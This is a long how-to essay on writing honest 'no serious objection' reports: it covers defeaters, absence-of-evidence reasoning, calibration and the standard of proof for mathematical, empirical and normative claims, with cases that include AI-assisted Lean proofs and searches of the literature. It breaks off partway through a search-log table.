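# How to report that you found no serious objection to a claim

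## What a report of "no serious objection" says

A null report is a statement that a search for serious objections to a claim found none. A referee makes one when she tells a journal that she sees no fatal problem in a manuscript. So does an engineer who signs off a colleague's design, or a language model that checks an argument and reports no serious flaw. The reader usually wants to know whether the claim is safe to rely on, but the writer knows only what he looked for, where he looked and what he found. Concluding from those results that the claim is safe takes an inference, which the sentence "there is no serious objection" leaves out.

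### Objections, and which of them are serious

An objection is a reason to reject a claim, to weaken it, or to distrust the argument that someone offers for it. This is close to the philosopher Trudy Govier's definition, which *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations* (Walton 2009) presents alongside several others. Govier defines an objection as an argument that something is wrong with either the conclusion or the case for it, so a bare question does not qualify. She also lists objections to the arguer, to the arguer's qualifications and to the way the argument is expressed, but these count here only so far as they give a reason to distrust the argument. For example, a bridge inspector's lack of engineering training is a reason to doubt a conclusion that rests on his judgement, but his poor writing is not.

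A serious objection is one that, if it holds, forces the claim's author to withdraw or weaken the claim, or changes what the reader should do. This is a lower bar than refutation, which Walton defines as a successful rebuttal, one that obliges the arguer to give up the argument. An objection that cuts "always" down to "usually" can be serious without refuting much. A serious objection can also turn out to be false, but to say that one *exists* is to say that one holds, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

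How serious an objection is depends on the wording of the claim. In an example from ICAR, a French laboratory that studies language, a person can't maintain that all swans are white while conceding that one is black, but a person who claims only that swans are generally white can treat the black one as an exotic exception. A report of no serious objection to a loosely worded claim may therefore reflect the loose wording more than the claim's merits.

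### Attacking the conclusion and attacking the support

In epistemology, a *defeater* is a consideration that removes or reduces someone's justification for believing something. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the support does not establish the conclusion, which may still be true.

*Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath 2021) illustrates rebutting and undercutting defeaters with one news story. Someone reads a BuzzFeed report that a public official suborned perjury, and believes it. If she then learns that two national newspapers independently reported that the official did not, she has a rebutting defeater. If she learns instead that BuzzFeed's reporters relied on a single anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter, she has an undercutting defeater. She has then lost her reason to think the official is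 guilty, though the official may still be guilty.

John Pollock drew this distinction in the early 1970s. It is now standard, though philosophers still argue about how undercutting works. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) describes an object that looks red under red lights. Knowing about the lights takes away the reason for calling the object red, but it doesn't show that the object isn't red, since red objects look red in red light too. In *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, Kelp uses a similar case to argue for defining defeat broadly, as information that gives a reason against holding a belief. A definition in terms of falsehood would leave out undercutting.

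An objection can also target a premise. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mark believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife tells him that Peter, an expert, said so. He then learns that John said it, and he thinks John knows little about computers. This discovery removes the premise that an expert reported the fault. It isn't evidence against a hardware fault, and an expert's word would still be good evidence of one. In a null report, such objections belong with the undercutting kind, because they too remove support for the conclusion but leave any other support intact.

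Someone who looks only for evidence that a claim is false can truthfully report finding none even when the only argument for the claim has failed. How much a failed argument matters depends on what other support the claim has. If three independent arguments support it, losing one may change little.

### Four things the sentence can mean

Suppose Ines, a town clerk, claims that moving the weekly market from Saturday to Sunday will raise the stallholders' takings. She adds in her memo to the council that there is "no serious objection." She could mean that none exists, that nobody has published one, that she could not construct one, or that nobody put one to her. Some of these can be true while others are false. For example, a serious objection could exist even if nobody put one to her.

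- **None exists, but somebody has published one.** The local paper prints a letter pointing out that no buses run on Sundays, so shoppers will stay at home. That would sink the claim if it were so. The letter-writer was using an old timetable, however; the buses do run, and nothing else tells against the move.
- **Nobody has published one, but Ines can construct one.** The paper has printed nothing. Ines goes down the list of stallholders and notices that the six biggest trade in the next town on Sundays.
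- **Ines could not construct one, but somebody put one to her.** She spends an afternoon on the question and comes up with nothing. The next morning a baker mentions that the only car park near the square is shut on Sundays.
- **Nobody put one to her, but one exists.** The car park is shut on Sundays, and Ines has shown the memo to no one.

Only the first reading is about the market. The others are about the local paper, Ines's ingenuity and the people she talks to, and each supports the first only if we make a further assumption.

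An inference from the published record assumes that an objection would have been published and that Ines would have seen it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's notion of *epistemic coverage* captures this assumption. *The epistemology of absence based inference* explains that a person has coverage through a source when, for a high proportion of the relevant facts, relying on the source gives her evidence of a fact if and only if it is a fact. A flight database comes close. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes, such a database represents the absence of a flight by not listing one, so a traveller can infer from a missing listing that there is no flight. A local newspaper has nothing like that coverage of the faults in council memos. In any case, Ines can vouch only for a literature null, the finding that no serious objection turned up in what others have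 written. That finding doesn't settle whether anyone has published one.

If you try to construct an objection and fail, the result is a construction null. Concluding from it that there is no serious objection is like an inference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: I have no sister, because if I had one I would know. That inference is safe because hardly anyone has a sister without knowing it. The premise "If there were a serious objection, I would have thought of it" has the same form but is much less often true.

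Silence from other people is weaker still unless the writer says whom she asked, what she showed them and whether they had any reason to speak up. Tuzet's *On the Absence of Evidence* recounts an American case in which the government found a marijuana field on Robert Fuesting's land and charged him with intent to distribute. Fuesting offered testimony that his bank accounts and tax returns showed no large sums. The judge excluded it, finding too many plausible explanations for their absence. A council that hears no complaint about a memo should likewise consider how many ordinary explanations there are for the silence.

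### Why the report needs three parts

In a usable null report, you describe how you searched and the strongest objection you found, then infer from both how likely it is that a serious objection exists.

If the report does not describe the search, the reader cannot tell which of the four meanings the writer intended, or whether the search took ten minutes or a month. Tuzet imagines someone who looks for Robert in a room by checking behind the door, under the bed and inside the wardrobe. Not finding him gives that person a good deal of evidence that Robert is not in the room, but none about the room next door. A reader who does not know which room the person searched cannot use the result to judge whether Robert is in either one.

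If a report leaves out the strongest objection, the reader has to trust the writer's judgment of what counts as "serious". Ines may have noticed that some regular customers go to church on Sunday mornings and judged the objection minor. A councillor who knows the town might disagree, but only if the report mentions it. Minor objections also matter because, as Pollock argued when he revised his earlier theory, a defeater too weak to defeat an inference outright may still reduce the strength of its conclusion. A writer who leaves out all the minor objections therefore makes the claim look stronger than the search showed it to be. A perceptive minor objection is also evidence, though not proof, that the search was able to find problems.

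The inference is the part writers most often leave to the reader, who lacks the information to draw it well. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) describes a cabin in the snow with no bear tracks around it. Normally the clean snow is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, the snow would be clean whether or not a bear had visited, so the lack of tracks is no evidence. Someone told only that there were no tracks wouldn't know about the friend. The writer of a null report often knows of a similar problem, such as a closed archive or a specialist who never replied, and has to allow for it in the conclusion.

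### Four outcomes and two rates

Two rates describe how good a search is. The detection rate is the chance that the search reports a serious objection when one exists, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it reports one when none exists. Suppose the organisers of a test give a reviewer twenty claims that they know have serious flaws and twenty that have none. If she reports a serious flaw in fifteen of the first twenty and two of the second, her estimated detection rate is 75% and her estimated false-alarm rate is 10%.

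| | Searcher reports a serious objection | Searcher reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **A serious objection exists** | Detection | Miss: the claim has a serious fault and the reader hears of none |
| **No serious objection exists** | False alarm: the objection she reports does not hold | Correct null report |

Every null report belongs in the right-hand column, but the reader cannot see which row it is in, so the writer's record of false alarms is not enough to judge it by. A reviewer who approves everything never raises a false alarm, yet her approvals carry no information because she would have given them whether or not the claim was sound. A high detection rate is not enough on its own either, since a reviewer can detect every flaw by objecting to everything.

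Calibration, which is separate from skill at searching, is the match between how confident someone says she is and how often she is right. If Ines is well calibrated and writes a hundred memos, each saying she is 90% sure that no serious objection exists, about ten of the claims will have one. A mediocre searcher can be well calibrated if she claims little confidence, while an excellent one who writes "certain" when she should write "probably" is badly calibrated. The reader needs the detection rate to know how much the search could add, and calibration to know whether to take the stated confidence at face value.

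### The two opposite errors

One error is to treat an unsuccessful search as proof. Logicians call this the argument from ignorance, or *argumentum ad ignorantiam*. Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam* defines it as claiming that a proposition is true simply because nobody has proved it false, or false simply because nobody has proved it true. The name comes from John Locke. ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance* reproduces the 1690 passage in which he describes debaters who require an opponent to accept their proof or produce a better one. Locke answered that an opponent's not knowing a better proof does not show that theirs is right.

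Tuzet shows what is wrong with two arguments about silicone breast implants. One concludes that the implants are safe because there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe, and the other concludes that they are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. If nobody has run any tests, both premises are true, but the conclusions contradict each other. Tuzet distinguishes a strong version of this kind of argument, which concludes that the claim is true, from a weak one, which concludes that it is *plausibly* true. The strong version is a fallacy by any standard. The weak one can be reasonable, depending on the background knowledge and how thorough the search for evidence was.

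Tuzet also describes a normative version, in which the lack of evidence against a claim means that people should *treat* it as true. Courts need such rules. When judges acquit someone under the presumption of innocence, they decide to treat him as innocent, whether or not they believe he is. Ines's council could likewise decide to adopt any plan that draws no objection by Friday. That rule would help the council get business done, but the council would learn very little about the stallholders' takings from the lack of objections.

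It is also a mistake to treat an unsuccessful search as worthless, because finding nothing lowers the probability that a serious objection exists if the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. Stephens shows more generally that failing to find evidence of something is evidence against it whenever someone has looked, was not already certain, and was more likely to find the evidence if the thing existed than if it did not. Under those conditions, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, invoked it when inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. When nobody looks, both rates are about zero, so finding nothing is not evidence. For example, having no side effects on record does not suggest that a drug is safe if no one has studied its side effects. How far a real search lowers the probability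 depends on the two rates and on how likely a serious objection was beforehand.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) point out that researchers in many sciences routinely draw inferences from negative evidence, although logic textbooks present this kind of inference as a mistake. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. The same seems true of most null reports.

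The reasoning about bear tracks can also apply to arguments, including objections, as Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*. They consider a reasoner who does not know how many good arguments for a hypothesis exist. They assume that the more there are, the more probable the hypothesis is and the more likely she is to have found one by now. They also assume that once she knows the number, whether she has found any makes no further difference to the hypothesis's probability. It follows that finding no good argument for the hypothesis lowers its probability. If the hypothesis is the negation of a claim, then finding no good argument against the claim raises the claim's probability. This covers rebutting objections. To cover undercutting objections, the hypothesis has to be that the argument for the claim is unsound.

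Writers of null reports easily overlook a restriction on the proof. The same reasoning works in both directions, so a person who counts the missing arguments on only one side has left out part of the evidence. Eva and Hartmann allow one-sided counting only in special cases, where the reasoner has no view about what arguments the other side might have. Ines is not in that position. If she has found no good reason to think that takings would fall on a Sunday, and none to think that they would rise, her failure to find an objection gives the council little ground for moving the market.

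## Decide what would count as a serious objection to this kind of claim

Before Ines looks for objections to moving the market, she should write down what would make her withdraw or weaken the claim. If she waits until after the search, she can call any objection she found minor, and nobody will know whether she would have called it minor beforehand. One sentence is enough: "I would give this up if I learned that ..."

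How she can finish the sentence depends on the kind of claim. A mathematician can sometimes rule out every way a theorem could fail, but nobody can do that for a claim about market takings. For a claim about what the council ought to do, the answer depends partly on what the councillors already accept.

### Mathematical claims that have a proof

A single counterexample proves a theorem about every number false, which makes it a rebutting objection. If a step in the proof does not follow from the steps before it, that gap is an undercutting objection, and the theorem remains unproved until somebody closes it. Both objections are serious, but they show different things, so a referee who "found nothing wrong" should specify whether she looked for counterexamples, read every step, or did both.

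A computer can now look for gaps in a proof better than a referee can. Mathematicians can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small piece of code called the kernel checks them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel uses basic logical axioms to make sure there are no gaps. The kernel is conventional software, so the error rates of language models as judges of proofs don't apply to it.

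On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. The function's zeros are closely connected to how prime numbers are spread along the number line. The proof runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

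The checker itself could still have a bug, so the verifiers ran several checkers written in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Mint reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also worked from an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. After these checks, the possibility of an unnoticed gap in the proof is no longer a serious objection.

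The certificate covers the statement separately because no proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) points out that Lean code can run without errors and still leave the Riemann hypothesis unproved if the code states the wrong proposition or assumes an unproved one.

In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved problem 124 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A proof checker had accepted the solution. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that mathematicians then noticed that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Specialists had overlooked the omission for years. Terence Tao explained that without the condition, the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle had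 proved this easier version, and although its proof had no gap, it did not settle the harder problem.

The Riemann verifiers had better protection against this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year and a half before the proof appeared, so Alpöge did not choose the wording. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that he had proved exactly the proposition in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics reports that he also tested whether it yields other propositions known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A badly worded statement would probably fail that test.

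The complaint that no human understands the proof yet remains true. The mathematician Daniel Litt made it while calling the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Alpöge admits he does not follow all of its arguments. This is a serious objection to the claim that mathematicians know why the hypothesis is true, but it gives no reason to doubt the hypothesis itself. A writer who claims only that the hypothesis is true can report that no counterexample exists.

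### Mathematical beliefs that have no proof

Without a proof, mathematicians can report only that nobody has found a counterexample, and even an enormous search can mislead them. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit from 2 onwards, at least as many numbers have an odd number of prime factors as have an even number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has three, while 1 has zero, which is even. Up to 8, five numbers have an odd count and three have an even one; up to 10, there are five of each. Brian Haselgrove proved in *A Disproof of a Conjecture of Pólya* (1958) that the conjecture fails somewhere. Minoru Tanaka then showed in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function* (1980) that it first fails at 906,150,257. Anyone who had checked every limit from 2 to 906 million could have truthfully reported finding no counterexample.

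Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that on a flat-sided solid, in any number of dimensions, you can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in no more steps than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos announced a counterexample with 86 faces in 43 dimensions. This left open a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of steps needed is at most some fixed polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.

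No single solid can refute the weaker version, because some polynomial is always large enough to cover it. A refutation needs an infinite family of solids on which the shortest routes between some corners outgrow every polynomial. Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that OpenAI released a disproof in November 2026, found by its AI and checked in Lean. Someone who looked for a counterexample without first working out what would count as one could have spent years examining individual solids without settling the question.

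The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the claim that no fast method exists for solving a certain puzzle, so a serious objection would be a fast method. In *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, Port explains the puzzle with a party. The host has a list of conditions about who will come and wants a guest list that meets them all. In the relevant version, called 3-SAT, each condition involves at most three guests, such as "Sofia comes, or Oskar comes, or Viktor stays away". With *n* possible guests there are 2ⁿ guest lists. For 266 guests, there are more lists than atoms in the known universe.

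A method's running time can be written as 2 to the power δ*n*. Trying every list gives δ = 1. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* lists improvements that lowered δ to about 0.88 in 1979 and, with the help of random choices, to about 0.39 in 2011. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis that δ has a lower limit above zero. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, known as SETH, that limit approaches 1 as the conditions get longer.

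On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation by one of their AI models. In a 2026 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the running time of OpenAI's method at roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). The exponent is *n* times 1/√log *n*, and that fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For any positive δ, however small, the method therefore takes less time than 2^(δ*n*) once *n* is large enough, so no such δ sets a floor on the running time. SETH implies the ordinary hypothesis, so SETH is false too.

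Here too the formal statement differs from the informal one. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper, though one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The difference is a serious objection to "Lean has verified the paper's exact bound" but no objection to "the hypothesis is false". Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology had this kind of difference in mind when he said that people must check whether the Lean statement matches the paper's claim.

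### Why so many people had found nothing

For about 25 years, much of the case for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a field-wide construction null. As Port describes it, attempts to find a faster method had failed, and the failures fed the belief that none was possible. But Seto's list showed δ falling, with long pauses, for as long as people worked on it, so the list never showed how low δ could go.

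A case from geometry suggests one reason why a field can miss an objection. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, for a given number of points on a plane, a slightly skewed square grid gives close to the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found an arrangement that does better, by about one percent for each doubling of the number of points. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* relays the mathematician Thomas Bloom's explanation of why people had missed it. The finder had to spend a lot of time on the problem, doubt Erdős enough to attempt a disproof, want to move the construction into a more abstract kind of number system, and know a specialised theory of such systems. Few people met all four conditions, so there had been much less searching for a counterexample than 80 years without one would suggest.

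These cases come from a selected list, so they cannot show how often conjectures fail. Lance Fortnow made this point in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), replying to colleagues who cited past surprises as a reason to doubt P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. He wrote that they ignore the vast majority of theorems, which went the way everyone expected. He also observed that complexity theory had produced no surprise on the same scale since the early 1990s, but that is now out of date.

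### What one specialist's probabilities were worth

A mathematician who has no proof can still give a probability. Boaz Barak argues for something similar in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012). He says that when a question may stay open for decades, refusing to hold any view ignores evidence, and that too much scepticism can harm science. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, published numerical estimates in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), and Seto reproduces them.

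| Conjecture | Williams's probability that it is true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 70% | False |
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | 25% | False |

After the refutation, Williams called himself a "prominent skeptic" of the hypothesis and said he felt vindicated, in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Yet he had given the hypothesis only a 30% chance of being false. He was a sceptic because much of the field built on it as though it were secure. Paturi said in the same interview that his first reaction was surprise.

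One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Williams scores 0.49 on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is worse than that but much better than the 0.90 of someone who had been 95% sure of the wrong answer. He scores 0.06 on the strong version, where he had gone against the opinion around him. In Geomblog's *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016), a co-author of a paper that relied on the strong hypothesis wrote that he and most of the people he had asked guessed it was true, though he added that this was far from universal.

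Two results are too few to show whether Williams is well calibrated, and these two are not independent, because refuting the weaker hypothesis also refutes the stronger one. In a passage that a user quotes on Stack Exchange (2019), Williams warned that the numbers were not rigorous and that the comparison between problems mattered more. His ranking has held up so far, since the only one of the three conjectures that nobody has refuted is the one he trusted most.

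Williams's figures are still a better model for a null report than a bare "nobody has found a faster algorithm". Fortnow thought Williams's 20% for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high, so a reader can see where the two disagree and ask each of them why. Seto is just as open, though he gives no figure for the strong hypothesis. He believed it was false, and wrote that he had no real grounds for thinking so.

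### Empirical claims

Suppose Ines bases her forecast on a neighbouring town, where average takings per stall rose by 12% in the year after the market moved to Sunday. The town may have scrapped its parking charges in the month of the move. That would be a confounder, a change that coincided with the move and could have raised takings by itself. Or perhaps the weakest stallholders refused to work on Sundays and left, which raised the average even though nobody sold more. The gain might also have disappeared in the second year.

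A rival explanation is serious if its truth would remove Ines's grounds for expecting higher takings in her town. She can write that test down before she starts. If takings rose because families came, rather than the tourists she had expected, her reason would be wrong. But her forecast could still be good if families near her own market are free on Sundays, and in that case the rival would not be serious. She can also check the parking charges and count the stallholders who left, but she can never show that her list of rivals is complete.

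The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the best scientific theories have the same weakness. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, but that reasoning works only if they thought of the true theory. One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's nineteenth-century theory of heredity, in which every part of the body throws off tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material, although that idea fitted his evidence equally well. Stanford finds that other leading scientists repeatedly missed alternatives in the same way, and that later scientists accepted some of those alternatives. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

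His argument is about how reliably scientists find rivals to their own best theory when they search for them, at least when the theory concerns things nobody can observe directly. It differs from the older complaint that most past theories turned out false, which is about the theories rather than the scientists.

Michael Devitt replies in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?* (2011) that scientists' methods and instruments have improved so much that the failures of Darwin's time are weak evidence of how often scientists fail now. Stanford answers this kind of reply in *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science* (2015). He argues that professional careers, peer review and the funding of large projects have made scientists less willing to pursue radical alternatives, so in this respect science may have got worse.

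Devitt and Stanford could both be partly right, since better instruments help scientists test a rival theory that somebody has proposed, but a grant committee can still discourage people from proposing one. Their disagreement matters for a null report because it is about who searches, with what tools and with what reasons to look. A writer can give those facts about her own search. Ines would report that she is one clerk with a spreadsheet and that she already favoured the move.

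The problem is also worse for some empirical claims than for others. If Ines claims only that the market took £4,310 last Saturday, there are few possible objections (a stallholder misreported, or she added up wrongly), and she can check nearly all of them. A forecast has far more possible rivals, and a theory about the basic constituents of matter has more still. The sociologist Andrew Pickering proposed that twentieth-century physics could have taken a different course and done without the quark. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, neither endorses the idea nor finds it silly, because how likely it is depends on how far the data force physicists to accept quarks.

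The strongest honest report on an empirical claim therefore gives a date and lists the explanations considered. Ines could write, "As of 3 March I had considered parking charges, the loss of weaker stalls, the weather and the second-year figures, and none of them accounts for the rise." The council can add to that list, which it could not do if she wrote "there is no other explanation".

### Normative claims

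Now suppose Ines goes further and writes that the council *should* move the market. A councillor objects that Sunday ought to be a day of rest. Sales figures can't support or refute that premise. The objection may be decisive for councillors who share it, even if takings would double, but it has no force for those who don't. Ines therefore has to ask whose premises she is using before she can call the objection serious or minor.

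The force of an objection varies from reader to reader only if its facts and logic are right. An objection that rests on a factual error, like the letter about the Sunday buses, fails for every audience, and so does one whose premises, once spelled out, do not support its conclusion.

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask whether an argument succeeds. Peter van Inwagen proposes a standard in *The Problem of Evil* (2006). He imagines two ideal debaters with unlimited time, arguing before an audience of ideal agnostics, who have no opinion about the conclusion and no preference about whether it is true. On his standard, an argument succeeds if its defender can convince that audience of the conclusion despite everything the opponent says. The defender does not have to convert the opponent, which would be much harder.

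He thinks that probably no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion meets even the easier standard. He reasons that if a well-known argument could win over an ideal neutral audience, many more philosophers would accept its conclusion than now accept any substantive thesis. If he is right, a philosopher who uses his standard can almost never report that there is no serious objection to an argument, because there will almost always be a reply that leaves fair-minded agnostics undecided.

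Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath challenge this approach in *Are There Any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017). One difficulty with any test of persuasion is that a listener's reaction depends on what she already believes about other matters. Two reasonable agnostics might hear the same argument and reach different conclusions. The alternative is to ask whether the premises give a reader good reason to accept the conclusion, even if they wouldn't persuade her. More arguments pass that test, but whoever applies it has to judge how good the reasons are and cannot leave the verdict to an imaginary audience.

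An objection can therefore be serious on van Inwagen's standard and not on the alternative, so anyone writing a null report about a philosophical or moral claim should state which standard they used and which premises they took for granted. Ines can honestly write, "If the council puts stallholders' takings ahead of keeping Sunday free of trade, I found no serious objection to the move." A councillor who rejects that condition will then know that the report does not apply to her.

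A single counterexample can refute some philosophical claims, as it can mathematical ones. Edmund Gettier's three-page 1963 paper gives two cases in which someone has a justified true belief that nearly all philosophers agree isn't knowledge. One good case was enough to refute the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, because that claim is universal. Most moral and political claims are not universal in this way, and their defenders can accommodate a difficult case by adding a qualification.

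### Objections from people who never existed

If Gettier had gone into another line of work, philosophers might have gone on for years without seeing the objection in his paper. Nathan Ballantyne developed this thought into an argument, in a talk that Pigliucci attended in 2012 and in *Counterfactual philosophers* (2014). Plenty of people who could have become philosophers chose other professions, and some philosophers died young. Ballantyne argues that if a group of these missing philosophers, trained in the same methods as you, had examined your best arguments for some belief and told you what they thought, you would very likely now have a defeater for that belief. He concludes that you should take seriously the possibility that the belief is not rational.

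Pigliucci reports several objections and Ballantyne's answers to them. One objection is that the missing philosophers might have found nothing, but Ballantyne thinks anyone with enough imagination will see that they probably would have found something. Another is that they might have agreed with you because they had the same training, and the answer is that shared methods don't guarantee shared conclusions. A third is that you might have a knockdown argument, but then you need reasons to think it is one.

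Another objection is that the missing arguments would cancel out, some attacking your view and others defending it. Ballantyne answers by considering two sources that conflict about what you would have learned. Presumably the point is that conflicting reports leave you unsure rather than restoring your original confidence. This seems right if you don't know which side's arguments would have been stronger. It also fits Eva and Hartmann's warning against counting missing arguments on only one side.

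Pigliucci's response was "so what?" Counterfactual philosophers do not exist, he argued, so philosophers can only go on answering the objections that real people raise. One of his readers asked what the imaginary philosophers add, since "what if there is a counterargument?" seems to raise the same worry without them. Pigliucci granted that they may just be a colourful way of putting it. He reports that Ballantyne wanted an argument for humility that stops short of scepticism.

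The reader's complaint seems mostly right, but the imaginary people do make a vague worry more specific. With them in mind, we can ask how many capable people have examined an argument, and how often one more of them has found something new. Hundreds of people might have examined a much-discussed argument in ethics, with new objections appearing only occasionally. Only one person had examined Ines's memo, and the next person to read it noticed the car park. Nobody can examine an objection that nobody has made, so the argument from imaginary people gives no reason to reject any particular claim. It is a reason to state less confidence, especially when few people have examined the claim.

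Pigliucci's point that nobody can consult the missing critics is also somewhat weaker now than it was in 2012. In the unit distance problem, the missing critic turned out to be a language model, which met Bloom's four conditions and produced the counterexample.

### The strongest report for each kind of claim

Ines's recommendation combines a forecast about takings with a judgement that takings should come first. Most practical recommendations are like this, and it is best to split them before searching for objections, so that each part gets its own test for what makes an objection serious and its own wording. Otherwise "no serious objection" would cover both the forecast, which has an open list of rival explanations, and the judgement, which is a premise that some readers reject.

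| Kind of claim | What would be serious | Strongest report available |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical, with a machine-checked proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim, or an extra assumption | "No counterexample exists", once people have checked the statement and the axioms |
| Mathematical, with an ordinary proof | A counterexample, or a gap in the proof | "I read every step and found no gap" |
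| Mathematical, without a proof | A counterexample, in whatever form the claim requires (a number, an endless family, a method) | "Nobody has found one by these methods or below this limit", with a probability |
| Empirical | A rival explanation, confounder or new result that would remove the grounds for the claim | "As of this date, none of the following accounts for the evidence", with the list |
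| Normative or philosophical | An objection with its facts and logic right, from premises the audience accepts | "Given these premises, and by this standard of success, I found none" |

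## Search what others have written against the claim

Once Ines has written down what would make her give up her claim, she can check whether anybody has published it. If she finds no serious objection, she has a literature null. How much the council can conclude from it depends on where she looked, which search terms she used and how much she read.

### Look for the objection as well as the topic

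Ines should begin by wording the claim in several ways, because authors in different places use different terms. For example, British writers discuss "Sunday trading", while Americans who study much the same question write about "blue laws", the old statutes that keep shops shut on Sundays. Someone who searches only for "Sunday trading" will miss most of what the Americans wrote.

She should then search for the objection in the words a critic would use. If the worry is that Sunday sales merely replace Saturday ones, "displacement" and "no increase in total sales" are better queries than "Sunday market takings". She can also add phrases that often appear in the titles of critical papers, such as "comment on", "reply to" and "failed to replicate".

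A single query misses most of the relevant papers. For *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built 1,111 computer science queries for which they had already collected the relevant papers. One Google Scholar query recovered about 10% of those papers on average. The best of three AI agents that reword their queries and follow citations recovered 35%. On a smaller set of 100, GPT-5.6-Sol recovered 65% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%. GPT-5.6-Sol used shorter queries, averaging three words to Gemini's five, and tried many keyword combinations. That may explain part of its lead, but it also made twice as many calls to its search tools.

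Citations lead to papers that keyword searches miss. In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent called PaperScout had to find 11 papers that use deep reinforcement learning to summarise videos. Four keyword searches found nine of them. The agent found the other two, whose titles don't mention reinforcement learning, only by following citations. Later works that cite the claim are the most useful place to look for objections, because critics usually cite what they criticise. Ines should then look for the author's reply and the critic's answer to it, since the author may have later dealt with an objection that looks decisive on its own.

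The same case shows how hard it is to know when to stop searching. PaperScout found the tenth paper on its sixth call, made 13 more calls that added nothing, and found the eleventh on its twentieth. A run of fruitless queries is weak evidence that nothing is left. The researchers who checked Pan and colleagues' answers by hand used a stricter rule. They planned a full round of alternative wordings and citation checks, assessed everything it returned, and stopped only if it produced no new relevant paper and changed neither their earlier judgements nor the meaning of the query. Ines can use the same rule if she plans the round before she sees the results.

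### Keep a log

PRISMA-S, which Melissa Rethlefsen and colleagues published in 2021, is a standard for reporting the literature searches behind systematic reviews. It has 16 items, and a null report about a market doesn't need all of them. The table adapts the most useful ones and adds a last row for the number of records read. PRISMA-S covers the number of records each source returned, but the number read is covered in the main PRISMA standard.

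| What to record | Ines's entry |
|---|---|
| Each database, and the site used to search it | EconLit through EBSCO; Google Scholar, first 200 results for each query |
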